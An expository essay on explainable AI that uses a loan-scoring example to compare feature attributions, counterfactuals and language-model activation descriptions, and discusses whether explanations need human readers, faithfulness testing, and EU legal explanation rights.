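# Do AI explanations need a human reader? The role of people in using and assessing explainable AI

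## What explanation methods produce and what makes an explanation good

Explainable AI (XAI) is AI research that aims to make models, or single outputs of models, understandable. An XAI method takes a model, and usually one input to it, and returns information about how the model arrived at its output, such as a coloured image, a list of scores, or a sentence or two. This information is the explanation output. The recipient is the person or system that gets it, such as a developer looking for faults, a doctor deciding whether to rely on a diagnosis, or someone a bank has turned down.

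Some models hardly need the help. Imagine a lender that scores loan applicants with one line of arithmetic:

score = 0.4 × income (in thousands) − 6 × number of late payments

Anyone who can multiply can work out a simple model's score and see what would change it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can take it in, even if they can inspect every weight.

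Neural networks are harder still, because nobody writes their rules. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the outputs fit the data. The result can have millions of variables, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes as "intricately connected in a large web of dependent behaviours". A developer can print all these numbers, but they have no labels. When a language model processes text, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, called an activation, that doesn't show which entries represent the topic and which the tone. Research in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability work, found that networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, so examining single neurons is not enough to work out what the numbers mean.

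Developers can choose a model that people can read directly, or keep an opaque one and apply a post-hoc method, which generates explanations for a finished model. Liao and Varshney (2022) note in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that most post-hoc methods approximate the model. Much of the argument about explanations comes from what these approximations leave out.

### Scores for the parts of an input

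A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The best-known method for tables of data is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order, and the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average one.

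Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50 and has one late payment, while the applicant at the desk earns 40 and has three.

| | Average applicant | This applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 40 | 0.4 | −4 |
| Late payments | 1 | 3 | −6 | −12 |
| Score | 14 | −2 | | −16 in total |

If we reveal the income first, the expected score drops from 14 to 10, and the late payments then lower it to −2. If we reveal the late payments first, it drops to 2 and then to −2. Both orders give −4 for income and −12 for late payments. For a linear model like this one, a feature's SHAP value is its weight × (this applicant's value − the average value).

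*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula on the condition that features are statistically independent, which they may well not be in lending. Suppose applicants who earn 40 have two late payments on average, and applicants with three late payments earn 45 on average. Learning the income alone now lowers the expected score to 4, since a low income hints at late payments, and learning the late payments alone lowers it to 0. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders gives −6 for income and −10 for late payments, rather than the −4 and −12 that assume independence, even though the lender's formula has not changed. An attribution therefore depends partly on how one chooses to treat the features not yet revealed.

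LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, can explain any classifier without access to its internals. It makes many variants of the input by removing pieces, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The small model's weights are the explanation. The pieces are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in a photograph, where LIME greys them out and the patches that matter most form a heatmap. LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g mimics the model f in the neighbourhood π of the input, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME therefore trades accuracy against readability, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

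### Counterfactuals and descriptions in words

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation does not need to convey the model's internal logic. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single smallest one, since people can change only some facts about themselves.

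If the lender approves every score of 0 or more, our applicant has at least two counterfactuals. An income of 45 would have raised the score to exactly 0, and one fewer late payment would have raised it to 4. The applicant cannot undo past late payments, so a rise in income is the better prospect, even though late payments have three times the attribution (−12, compared with −4 for income).

Newer methods put a language model's internal states into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards close reconstruction. The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy. A related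 approach, *Activation Oracles* (2025), trains models to answer arbitrary questions about activations.

These texts have helped in practice. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions pointed to a representation of the user as a native Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training examples consistent with this. But reconstruction does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions often contain false statements. One named a Korean chronicle that was not mentioned in the input text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another language model penalises them. This works for claims about the input, which the judge can check against the text, but claims about what the model was computing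 can't be checked in the same way. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such descriptions "plausible" rather than "true" because no record of the computation exists to compare them with.

### What the refused applicant still does not know

The applicant can learn from the attributions of −4 and −12 that, compared with the average applicant, a lower income subtracted 4 points and extra late payments subtracted 12. Users also ask other kinds of questions. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications, collected more than 50 questions that users ask, and sorted them into nine categories. In Liao and Varshney's account of that work, feature attributions suit the question "why", and counterfactuals suit "how to be that", meaning how to get a different result.

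The attributions do not include the cut-off or explain why a late payment should lower our applicant's score by 6 points rather than 2. They would also still be −4 and −12 if one of the three late payments belonged to a stranger with a similar name. Wachter and colleagues list three things an affected person may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to know what to change. The two numbers help somewhat with the first but little with the others. Other formats also omit information. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with legal experts, included a credit refusal whose counterfactual rule required the variable "checking_account" to exceed 0.50, without giving a currency or unit.

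### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in several respects, which researchers have often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable it seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish these two. Usefulness is how much the explanation improves what its recipient can do, so it depends on the recipient and the task.

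Because the lender's formula is known, it is easy to see that an explanation can be faithful, plausible or useful without being all three. Suppose the applicant's late payments were all a day late on a small phone bill. The attributions are still faithful, but the applicant may find it absurd that these payments outweigh income three to one, and without the cut-off the figures don't help in planning a new application. Now suppose a clerk explains that the bank refused because the applicant changed jobs last month. That is a plausible reason for a bank to give, but it is not faithful, because the formula has no term for employment history. Nor is it useful, because an applicant who stays in the same job for a year on the same pay will score −2 again.

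Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which explanations are useful without being faithful or plausible. A system highlights words in a text as the grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. None of the highlighting has anything to do with the model's reasoning, but users do better with this system because the implausible explanations they see when the model errs put them on their guard. Jacovi and Goldberg admit the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

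They regard the clerk's kind of explanation as the dangerous one. If a prediction that a defendant will reoffend comes with a convincing but false account of its grounds, a judge may act on that account. Researchers have not settled how to detect such cases. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary by task and model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

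Real explanations can also help people recognise a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf, first alone and then with LIME heatmaps. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing the heatmaps, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students judged the same pictures twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for part of the change, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

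### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well a recipient can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations. In forward simulation, the recipient gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the recipient sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered input. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. For example, in *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), Google's model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. If the explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled the model, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove the error. With the new names, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

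The loan applicant would do badly at this with only the attributions −4 and −12. The task becomes trivial if the applicant also knows the two averages and that the model is linear. Losing 4 points for a shortfall of 10 thousand means 0.4 points per thousand, and losing 12 points for two extra late payments means 6 points each, so the applicant can compute anybody's score. The attributions are equally faithful in both cases, and only the accompanying information differs.

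Researchers differ on what simulatability measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a measure of usefulness, while Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the ways researchers have tried to measure faithfulness. It is probably safest to count it as one kind of usefulness, since predicting a model is only one of the tasks people may have. For example, a loan applicant who can predict every score may still be unable to get a loan.

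### Three kinds of evaluation

How to measure the quality of an explanation depends on the resources available. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a scheme that the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The lender would give attributions to some of its loan officers and see whether they catch more bad decisions than their colleagues. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the scores of invented applicants. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality, without involving people. If the formula favors explanations with fewer features, our two-feature attribution would score very well whether or not any applicant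 understood it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this last kind of evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the type of model, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical. Each step away from the real application saves money and time but adds an assumption. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, separate two such assumptions, that a substitute task resembles the real one and that a substitute measure tracks what people need. Researchers tend to choose the savings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, found that they rarely test explanations in real applications.

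Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", but researchers now disagree about what role this human should play. One influential view, which draws partly on Liao and Varshney, is that an explanation has no effect until a person interprets it, so XAI methods can be deployed only within a human-computer interaction and researchers must assess them with people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is accurate, because their judgement measures its plausibility. A third view is that machines can also receive explanations. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give their descriptions of activations to an AI agent that audits another model.

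## The view that an explanation needs a human reader

A self-driving car may carry a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person in the camera's picture and gives each box a confidence score. The car's control software can act on this output without anyone understanding it. For example, it may brake whenever a box lies in the car's path and the confidence exceeds 0.9. Now suppose an XAI method produces a heatmap of the same detection, with the most influential pixels in red. The control software has no rule for heatmaps, so the heatmap changes nothing until an engineer looks at it. The engineer may notice that most of the red lies on the stripes of the zebra crossing rather than on the pedestrian, then collect photographs of people crossing elsewhere and retrain the detector.

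This contrast suggests an argument that XAI needs people:

1. An XAI method produces information about a model.
2. To deploy a method is to put its output to work, so that it makes a difference to what happens.
3. Information about a model makes no difference until a recipient interprets it and acts on the interpretation.
4. Only people can interpret explanation outputs.
5. Therefore, developers can deploy XAI methods only within a human-computer interaction.

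Someone who accepts this will probably also think that a deployed method is only as good as the difference it makes, and that researchers must therefore assess XAI methods with people.

Premise 3 supports the argument less than it seems to. The detector's box and confidence are also information, and they too would be useless if no recipient acted on them. The difference is that engineers have written a fixed rule for responding to a detection but not to a heatmap, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4. The best defence of premise 4 is that the right response to an explanation depends on what somebody is trying to do. Red stripes on a zebra crossing give an engineer reason to gather new photographs, a lawyer reason to ask who tested the detector, and a passenger reason to take the bus. It is hard to write all of these responses into a rule in advance, but some are easy enough, and a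 program that slowed the car whenever most of the red fell outside the box would be a counterexample to premise 4.

### Three readings of "only"

The conclusion is ambiguous, and people who agree with it may be agreeing with different claims.

On a conceptual reading, something is an explanation only if someone can understand it. This reading requires a theory that includes the audience in the definition of explanation, and the audience must be human. It also depends on what "can" means. If it is enough that some expert could understand the output given a month, the condition excludes very little. If the actual recipient must be able to understand it, the same heatmap is an explanation for an engineer who can understand it but not for a passenger who can't.

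Read as a practical claim, the view is that an explanation method's output has no effect until a person acts on it. This is a claim about what engineers have built and could build, so no theory of explanation can establish it. One working system in which a program uses explanation outputs would refute it as a universal claim, although it could still be true of most uses.

On an evaluative reading, the view is that an explanation's quality depends on the person and the task. This requires the same output to serve some people or purposes better than others. This is clearly true of usefulness, since the refused applicant's two attributions help someone far more if they also know the averages and that the model is linear. But quality can depend on the person and still be predictable without a trial, as a shop can often tell whether a shoe will fit from a couple of measurements of the foot. The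 conclusion that researchers must run user studies therefore needs a further premise, that no easier method predicts which explanations help.

### What people want to know when they ask why

Much of the support for this view comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and identified several findings that the XAI field had largely missed. Miller complained that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.

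Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they only ask why it happened. The alternative they have in mind, which Miller calls the foil, can change the answer. Suppose our applicant has a neighbour and a colleague who applied to the same lender, which approves scores of 0 or more.

| | Applicant | Neighbour | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
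| Income (thousands) | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Score | −2 | 10 | 2 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved | Approved |

The answer to the applicant's question "why me and not my neighbour?" is late payments, which account for the whole 12-point gap. The answer to "why me and not my colleague?" is income, which accounts for the whole 4-point gap. SHAP's attributions instead explain the difference from the average applicant, which our applicant may never have thought to ask about. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because one needs to know only what differs between the two cases and not every cause of the event.

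People also select among causes when they explain an event. They rarely expect the complete cause, and are used to picking one or two causes out of very many, with some bias in how they pick. They prefer causes to statistics. A loan applicant told that 30% of similar borrowers default will probably not be satisfied without some explanation of why they default.

Finally, explanations are social. They transfer knowledge through conversation or other interaction, and the explainer adapts them to what the listener already seems to believe. For example, a loan officer who sees that an applicant knows about the late payments will skip that part and explain the cut-off. For these reasons, Miller regards explainable AI as "ultimately" a problem of human-agent interaction that more AI alone will not solve.

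Miller's findings are good evidence for the evaluative reading when the recipient is a person, but they are not evidence that the recipient has to be a person, because Miller chose to study everyday explanations and defined these as explanations given to a person. The contrastive finding does not by itself require a human reader either. Someone has to choose whether to compare with the neighbour or the colleague, but the answer can then be worked out by subtraction.

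### The same output for different recipients

Liao and Varshney argue that explainability lies in how the recipient perceives and receives the explanation, and is not intrinsic to the model. A developer can expose every detail of how a model works and still overwhelm the recipient. The right information depends on what the recipient already knows and wants to do, both of which can change even for the same person. A doctor who starts using a tool that predicts patients' risks wants an overview of it, and later, when treating someone, wants to know how it produced that patient's score.

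This is the evaluative reading, and Liao and Varshney do not commit to the conceptual one. They define XAI by its goal of making AI understandable to people and deliberately avoid the question of what counts as an explanation. They also recommend measures of faithfulness for catching faulty explanations, so they don't think quality depends entirely on the recipient.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give a more specific reason why the recipient's knowledge matters. They compare the approximations that most XAI methods build to scientific models such as Newtonian physics. Engineers use Newton's laws every day because they know roughly where the laws break down, and the designers of GPS satellites know to allow for general relativity. An approximation may mislead recipients who don't know its limits, but it is useful to those who do, and can even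 be better than a single explanation because they can use it to answer new "what if" questions.

Suppose the lender changes its formula to ignore any income above 44. LIME could still report that each extra thousand of income adds 0.4 points, which is correct near the applicant's income of 40. The applicant works out that a raise of 5 thousand will bring the score from −2 to 0, gets the raise, applies again and scores −0.4. An analyst at the bank who knew that LIME is only reliable near the original input would have tried an income of 45 before promising anything. The same output, equally faithful near the original input, helps the analyst but leads the applicant to waste an application.

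In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) extend the argument from what makes explanations good to how researchers should test them. They treat an explanation as an intermediate step towards a goal, such as an engineer fixing a model, a scientist understanding how a model recognises cats, or a doctor coming to trust a diagnosis. Soundness, their word for faithfulness, concerns only the intermediate step. They conclude that researchers cannot avoid testing explanations with people "at some point", citing an experiment in which faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much explanations helped.

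I think "at some point" is logically right only if the goal involves a person, and all three of their goals do.

The requirement is also modest and leaves room for plenty of automatic testing before and after. The doctor's goal is more worrying than the other two, because a doctor can meet it by coming to trust a bad model. A convincing but false explanation, like the clerk's story about the applicant's change of job, might be the quickest way to create that trust.

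The field's vocabulary can obscure the step in which a person interprets the output. Zhong (2026) proposes *GFGE*, a general framework for generating explanations in which several software modules have "interpret" in their names. Zhong warns that running such a module only extracts or organises candidate evidence. Two people may interpret the same display differently, so researchers have to observe separately whether the output means anything to its recipient.

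### When the user's replies are part of the method

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods whose explanations vary with the user, whereas a heatmap is the same for everyone who looks at it. In agentic interpretability, a large language model proactively helps a user to understand it over a conversation of several turns. The model builds up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to choose what to explain next. The user in turn forms a better picture of the model.

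The examples are hypothetical. In one, a language-model version of the chess program AlphaZero teaches a strong player an idea that no human has had. The model infers from the player's answers that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then sets puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, so a different player would get different puzzles.

Loan decisions could work in a similar way. If the system lists three late payments and the applicant replies that one of them belongs to a stranger with a similar name, it would be useful to explain next how to correct the record. There seems to be some demand for this. In a survey of professionals that Mucsányi and colleagues review, 23 of 26 respondents wanted explanation tools that keep the context and allow follow-up questions.

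Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because the user's responses are part of the algorithm. Without the user, there is no finished explanation to score. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to making the human reader indispensable, and that makes it difficult to evaluate. Researchers can't show one fixed explanation to two groups, and they will struggle to reproduce a conversation or isolate what made it work. Kim and colleagues suggest that other language models could stand in for the user to some extent, but they still want to measure results on the final task, such as whether developers debug a model faster.

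They don't claim that all interpretability should work like this. A conversation depends on the model cooperating, so it may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to deceive. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that inspect a model's internals may be a better fit. Agentic interpretability therefore shows that some XAI methods need a human by design, which is a weaker claim than the conclusion of the argument above.

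### Correct answers and good answers

The conceptual reading reflects an older dispute about what an explanation is. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Tae Wan Kim (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, from pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. Suppose a kindergartner asks why his brother has Down's syndrome and a researcher hands him a paper about chromosome 21. The non-pragmatic theorist thinks the boy has received an explanation and failed to understand it, while the pragmatic theorist sees no point in such an explanation.

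In Carl Hempel's classic non-pragmatic account, to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular facts, all of which must be true. If we treat the lender's rule as a law of nature, we can explain why the lender refused our applicant as follows: the lender refuses every score below 0; the score is 0.4 × income − 6 × late payments; the applicant earns 40 and has three late payments; so the lender refuses. This derivation includes no audience. Hempel did not deny that explanations help people understand things, but Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product that a theory of explanation could leave out.

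Bas van Fraassen made the questioner part of explanation again. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes his analysis of a why-question as a triplet, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, here our applicant's refusal. X is the contrast class, such as the applicant and the neighbour. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. That might be the terms of the formula, or only the things the applicant can still change. X and R come from the questioner's knowledge and interests.

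This supports the conceptual reading less than it may seem to, because once somebody has fixed all three elements, the lender's formula determines the answer, whoever receives it. A follower of Hempel could accept the neighbour and colleague examples by treating them as two different facts to explain, a 12-point gap and a 4-point gap.

Peter Achinstein's theory supports this view better. According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), Achinstein treats explaining as an act intended to make someone understand by correctly answering a question. On that account, no one has explained anything until an engineer shows the heatmap on the server to a colleague to point out the fault. What makes something understandable depends on the other person's interests and background knowledge, and *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) notes that this apparently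 led Achinstein to refuse to define a numerical measure of how pertinent an answer is. The answer must still be correct, however well it suits its audience.

Páez often sides with this camp but objects that van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories lack any objectivity. He would rather have XAI aim at understanding than at explanation, mainly because explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, and he thinks nobody can give true explanations of an opaque network's individual decisions. Understanding is less demanding. Scientists understand gases and planets using idealisations that are literally false, and a doctor or parole officer, who will never have a computer scientist's expertise, might similarly understand a model through an approximation.

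If explanations don't have to be true, it is difficult to rule out the clerk's story. Tae Wan Kim raises this problem by asking why, if the aim is only to make oncologists trust an AI's diagnoses, one shouldn't give them a "hypnotizing explanation". He proposes a test with three conditions. The audience must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, the explanation must be reasonably accurate about how the AI works, and the audience's right answers must not be due to luck, which one can check by asking several variations of the questions.

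The clerk's story fails this test. An applicant who believes it will predict that staying in the old job on the same pay would have secured the loan, but the formula gives −2 either way. The test can reveal this error only because the formula determines the right answer. Even a theory built around the listener therefore needs a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on the listener.

### What survives if Hempel is right

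If Hempel is right, the conceptual reading is false, because the derivation of the applicant's refusal is an explanation even if the bank's server deletes it before anyone reads it. XAI researchers may use the word "explanation" differently, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability does mention a human. But if the claim is true only because of how researchers define a word, it doesn't help them decide how to deploy or test anything.

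Whichever side is right, the philosophy of explanation gives little support to the practical claim that XAI works only through human readers. A correct derivation that nobody reads won't help the applicant, even if it counts as an explanation, and whether a program could use it is an engineering question. If Achinstein is right, a heatmap that goes only to a program may not count as an explanation, but the program could still use it to slow the car.

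The evaluative reading is partly right. An explanation's usefulness depends on who reads it, but its faithfulness doesn't, and neither does the truth of a derivation's premises. Usefulness belongs to the psychological side of explanation, which Hempel set aside, but that is no reason for others to ignore it. A strict follower of Hempel could insist on user studies to find out whether loan officers catch more errors with attributions, without letting the officers' opinions decide whether the attributions are accurate.

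### Explanations that the law owes to people

The law specifies who must receive some explanations. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The customer asked for an explanation of the assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what this meant in practice.

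The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because this is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

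The ruling requires an explanation to be understandable to the customer and to describe the procedure the company actually applied, two requirements that the philosophers' theories tend to separate. A printout of a neural network's weights fails the first requirement, and the clerk's story, though easy to understand, fails the second. The ruling strongly supports the evaluative reading where a decision affects someone's life. It doesn't apply to the engineer with the heatmap, because nobody owes the engineer an explanation under the GDPR. The summary also requires that the person be able to understand the explanation, but it doesn't prescribe any test with people to check that they do.

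Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right. It covers most of the high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. The right applies when a deployer, such as a bank or employer, bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The explanation must cover the decision, which might include what a loan officer did with the score, but not necessarily the model's internals.

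It is less clear when this right begins. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. In the amended text, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 86 keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the requirements on these systems. One could argue that the right has existed since August 2026, because Annex III already lists the systems it covers, or that it will not cover any systems until the classification rules take effect.

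Article 111 of the amended Act supports the later date. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in service before the classification rules apply, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. But public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant whom a private bank refuses in December 2026 therefore probably can't rely on Article 86, and may still be unable to in 2028 if the bank leaves its system unchanged. The right under the GDPR, as the Court interpreted it, already applies.

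## The view that people should not judge whether an explanation is accurate

The Austrian customer could have told the court whether an explanation was easy to follow, but not whether it described the procedure that Dun & Bradstreet applied. Judging that would have required the information that the explanation was supposed to provide. Because of this difficulty, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should never measure faithfulness by asking people what they think of an explanation.

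### What people's approval measures

Suppose two XAI methods produce different heatmaps for the same detection by the self-driving car's pedestrian detector. Heatmap A ranks the stripes of the zebra crossing as most influential, then the pedestrian's body, then the head. Heatmap B ranks the body first, then the head, then the stripes. Volunteers would probably prefer B, because people recognise pedestrians by their bodies. But the heatmaps are supposed to show how the detector recognised this pedestrian, which the volunteers don't know. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model would not need the explanation. The volunteers can report only how well each heatmap matches the way they recognise pedestrians themselves, which is its plausibility.

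Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) write in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic measures, that a viewer can't tell whether a strange heatmap comes from a bad XAI method or from a good method applied to a bad model. An engineer who discards heatmap A because it looks wrong may lose the only evidence that the detector relies on zebra crossings.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is slightly too strong. An analyst who knows the lender's formula can check SHAP's attributions by hand, and anyone can see that a description is wrong if it mentions a Korean chronicle and the input text doesn't. But these people are comparing a claim with the formula or the text, and would get the same result even if they disliked the explanation. The rule is more defensible if it only bans using people's impressions of an explanation as evidence of its accuracy.

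Human judgement can also enter less openly, through scores that look objective because a program computes them. Many researchers ask annotators to outline the pedestrian, or to underline the words that justify an answer, and then score explanations by how much they overlap with these marks. The marks show what the model should use, which may not be what it did use, and we need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes. Heatmap B would score well on this test even if the detector had ignored the pedestrian. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a trivial method that always highlights the centre of the picture can also score well.

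Measuring what people do, rather than what they think, doesn't show whether an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong. It improves users' decisions even though it chooses what to highlight at random. They therefore accept user performance as a measure of usefulness, but not of faithfulness. They hold models whose developers call them inherently interpretable to the same standard. For example, some researchers treated a language model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

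### Randomising the model

If raters can't establish faithfulness, researchers need tests that compare explanations with the model itself. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue that an explanation of a model should at least change when the model does. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

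They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about shoes. If its heatmaps match those of a properly trained network, the matching heatmaps can't show what the proper network learned about how pictures relate to labels.

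Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. Their heatmaps of a bird stayed almost the same when all the weights were random. These heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data.

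With some other methods, a viewer could easily have missed changes that a calculation detected. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, the bird was still recognisable in the explanation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed so much that its rank correlation with the original was about zero.

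Passing these tests proves little, because a program that drew random dots using the network's weights as the random seed would also pass. A failure can also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network. The original failure therefore shows that guided backpropagation can produce a convincing heatmap without a trained model, but not that its heatmaps of trained models are always wrong. Researchers still use the check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where randomising the weights changed the heatmaps substantially.

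### Removing the important parts

The red parts of a heatmap are meant to be the ones that matter more to the output, and researchers can also test this directly. In a removal test, they delete the parts in the order the explanation ranks them and record how quickly the model's confidence or accuracy falls, with a faster fall indicating a better explanation.

Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.96 on the full picture, and we black out the three patches one at a time, in the order each heatmap gives.

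| Patches removed | Heatmap A (stripes, body, head) | Heatmap B (body, head, stripes) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Heatmap A scores better, with an average of 0.20 against 0.35 for B. If the detector reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, it misses this one after one removal in A's order and after two in B's. Over a thousand pictures, plotting the share of pedestrians the detector still finds after each removal would give a curve of falling accuracy. The test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the heatmaps, and the volunteers who preferred B would have chosen the less faithful one.

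Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that propose some version of removing or altering features in the order an explanation gives. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a very simple version, which counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than an equal change to the bottom-ranked feature does.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also design tests in which they know the right explanation in advance. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues is an informal example, because they chose training photographs in which snow predicted the label. In the pictures with two objects, if the label depends only on the digit and not the shape beside it, an accurate classifier must be using the digit, and a heatmap that highlights the shape is wrong. With ordinary photographs, the model may not use a planted cue, so researchers should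 first check that adding or removing the cue changes the output.

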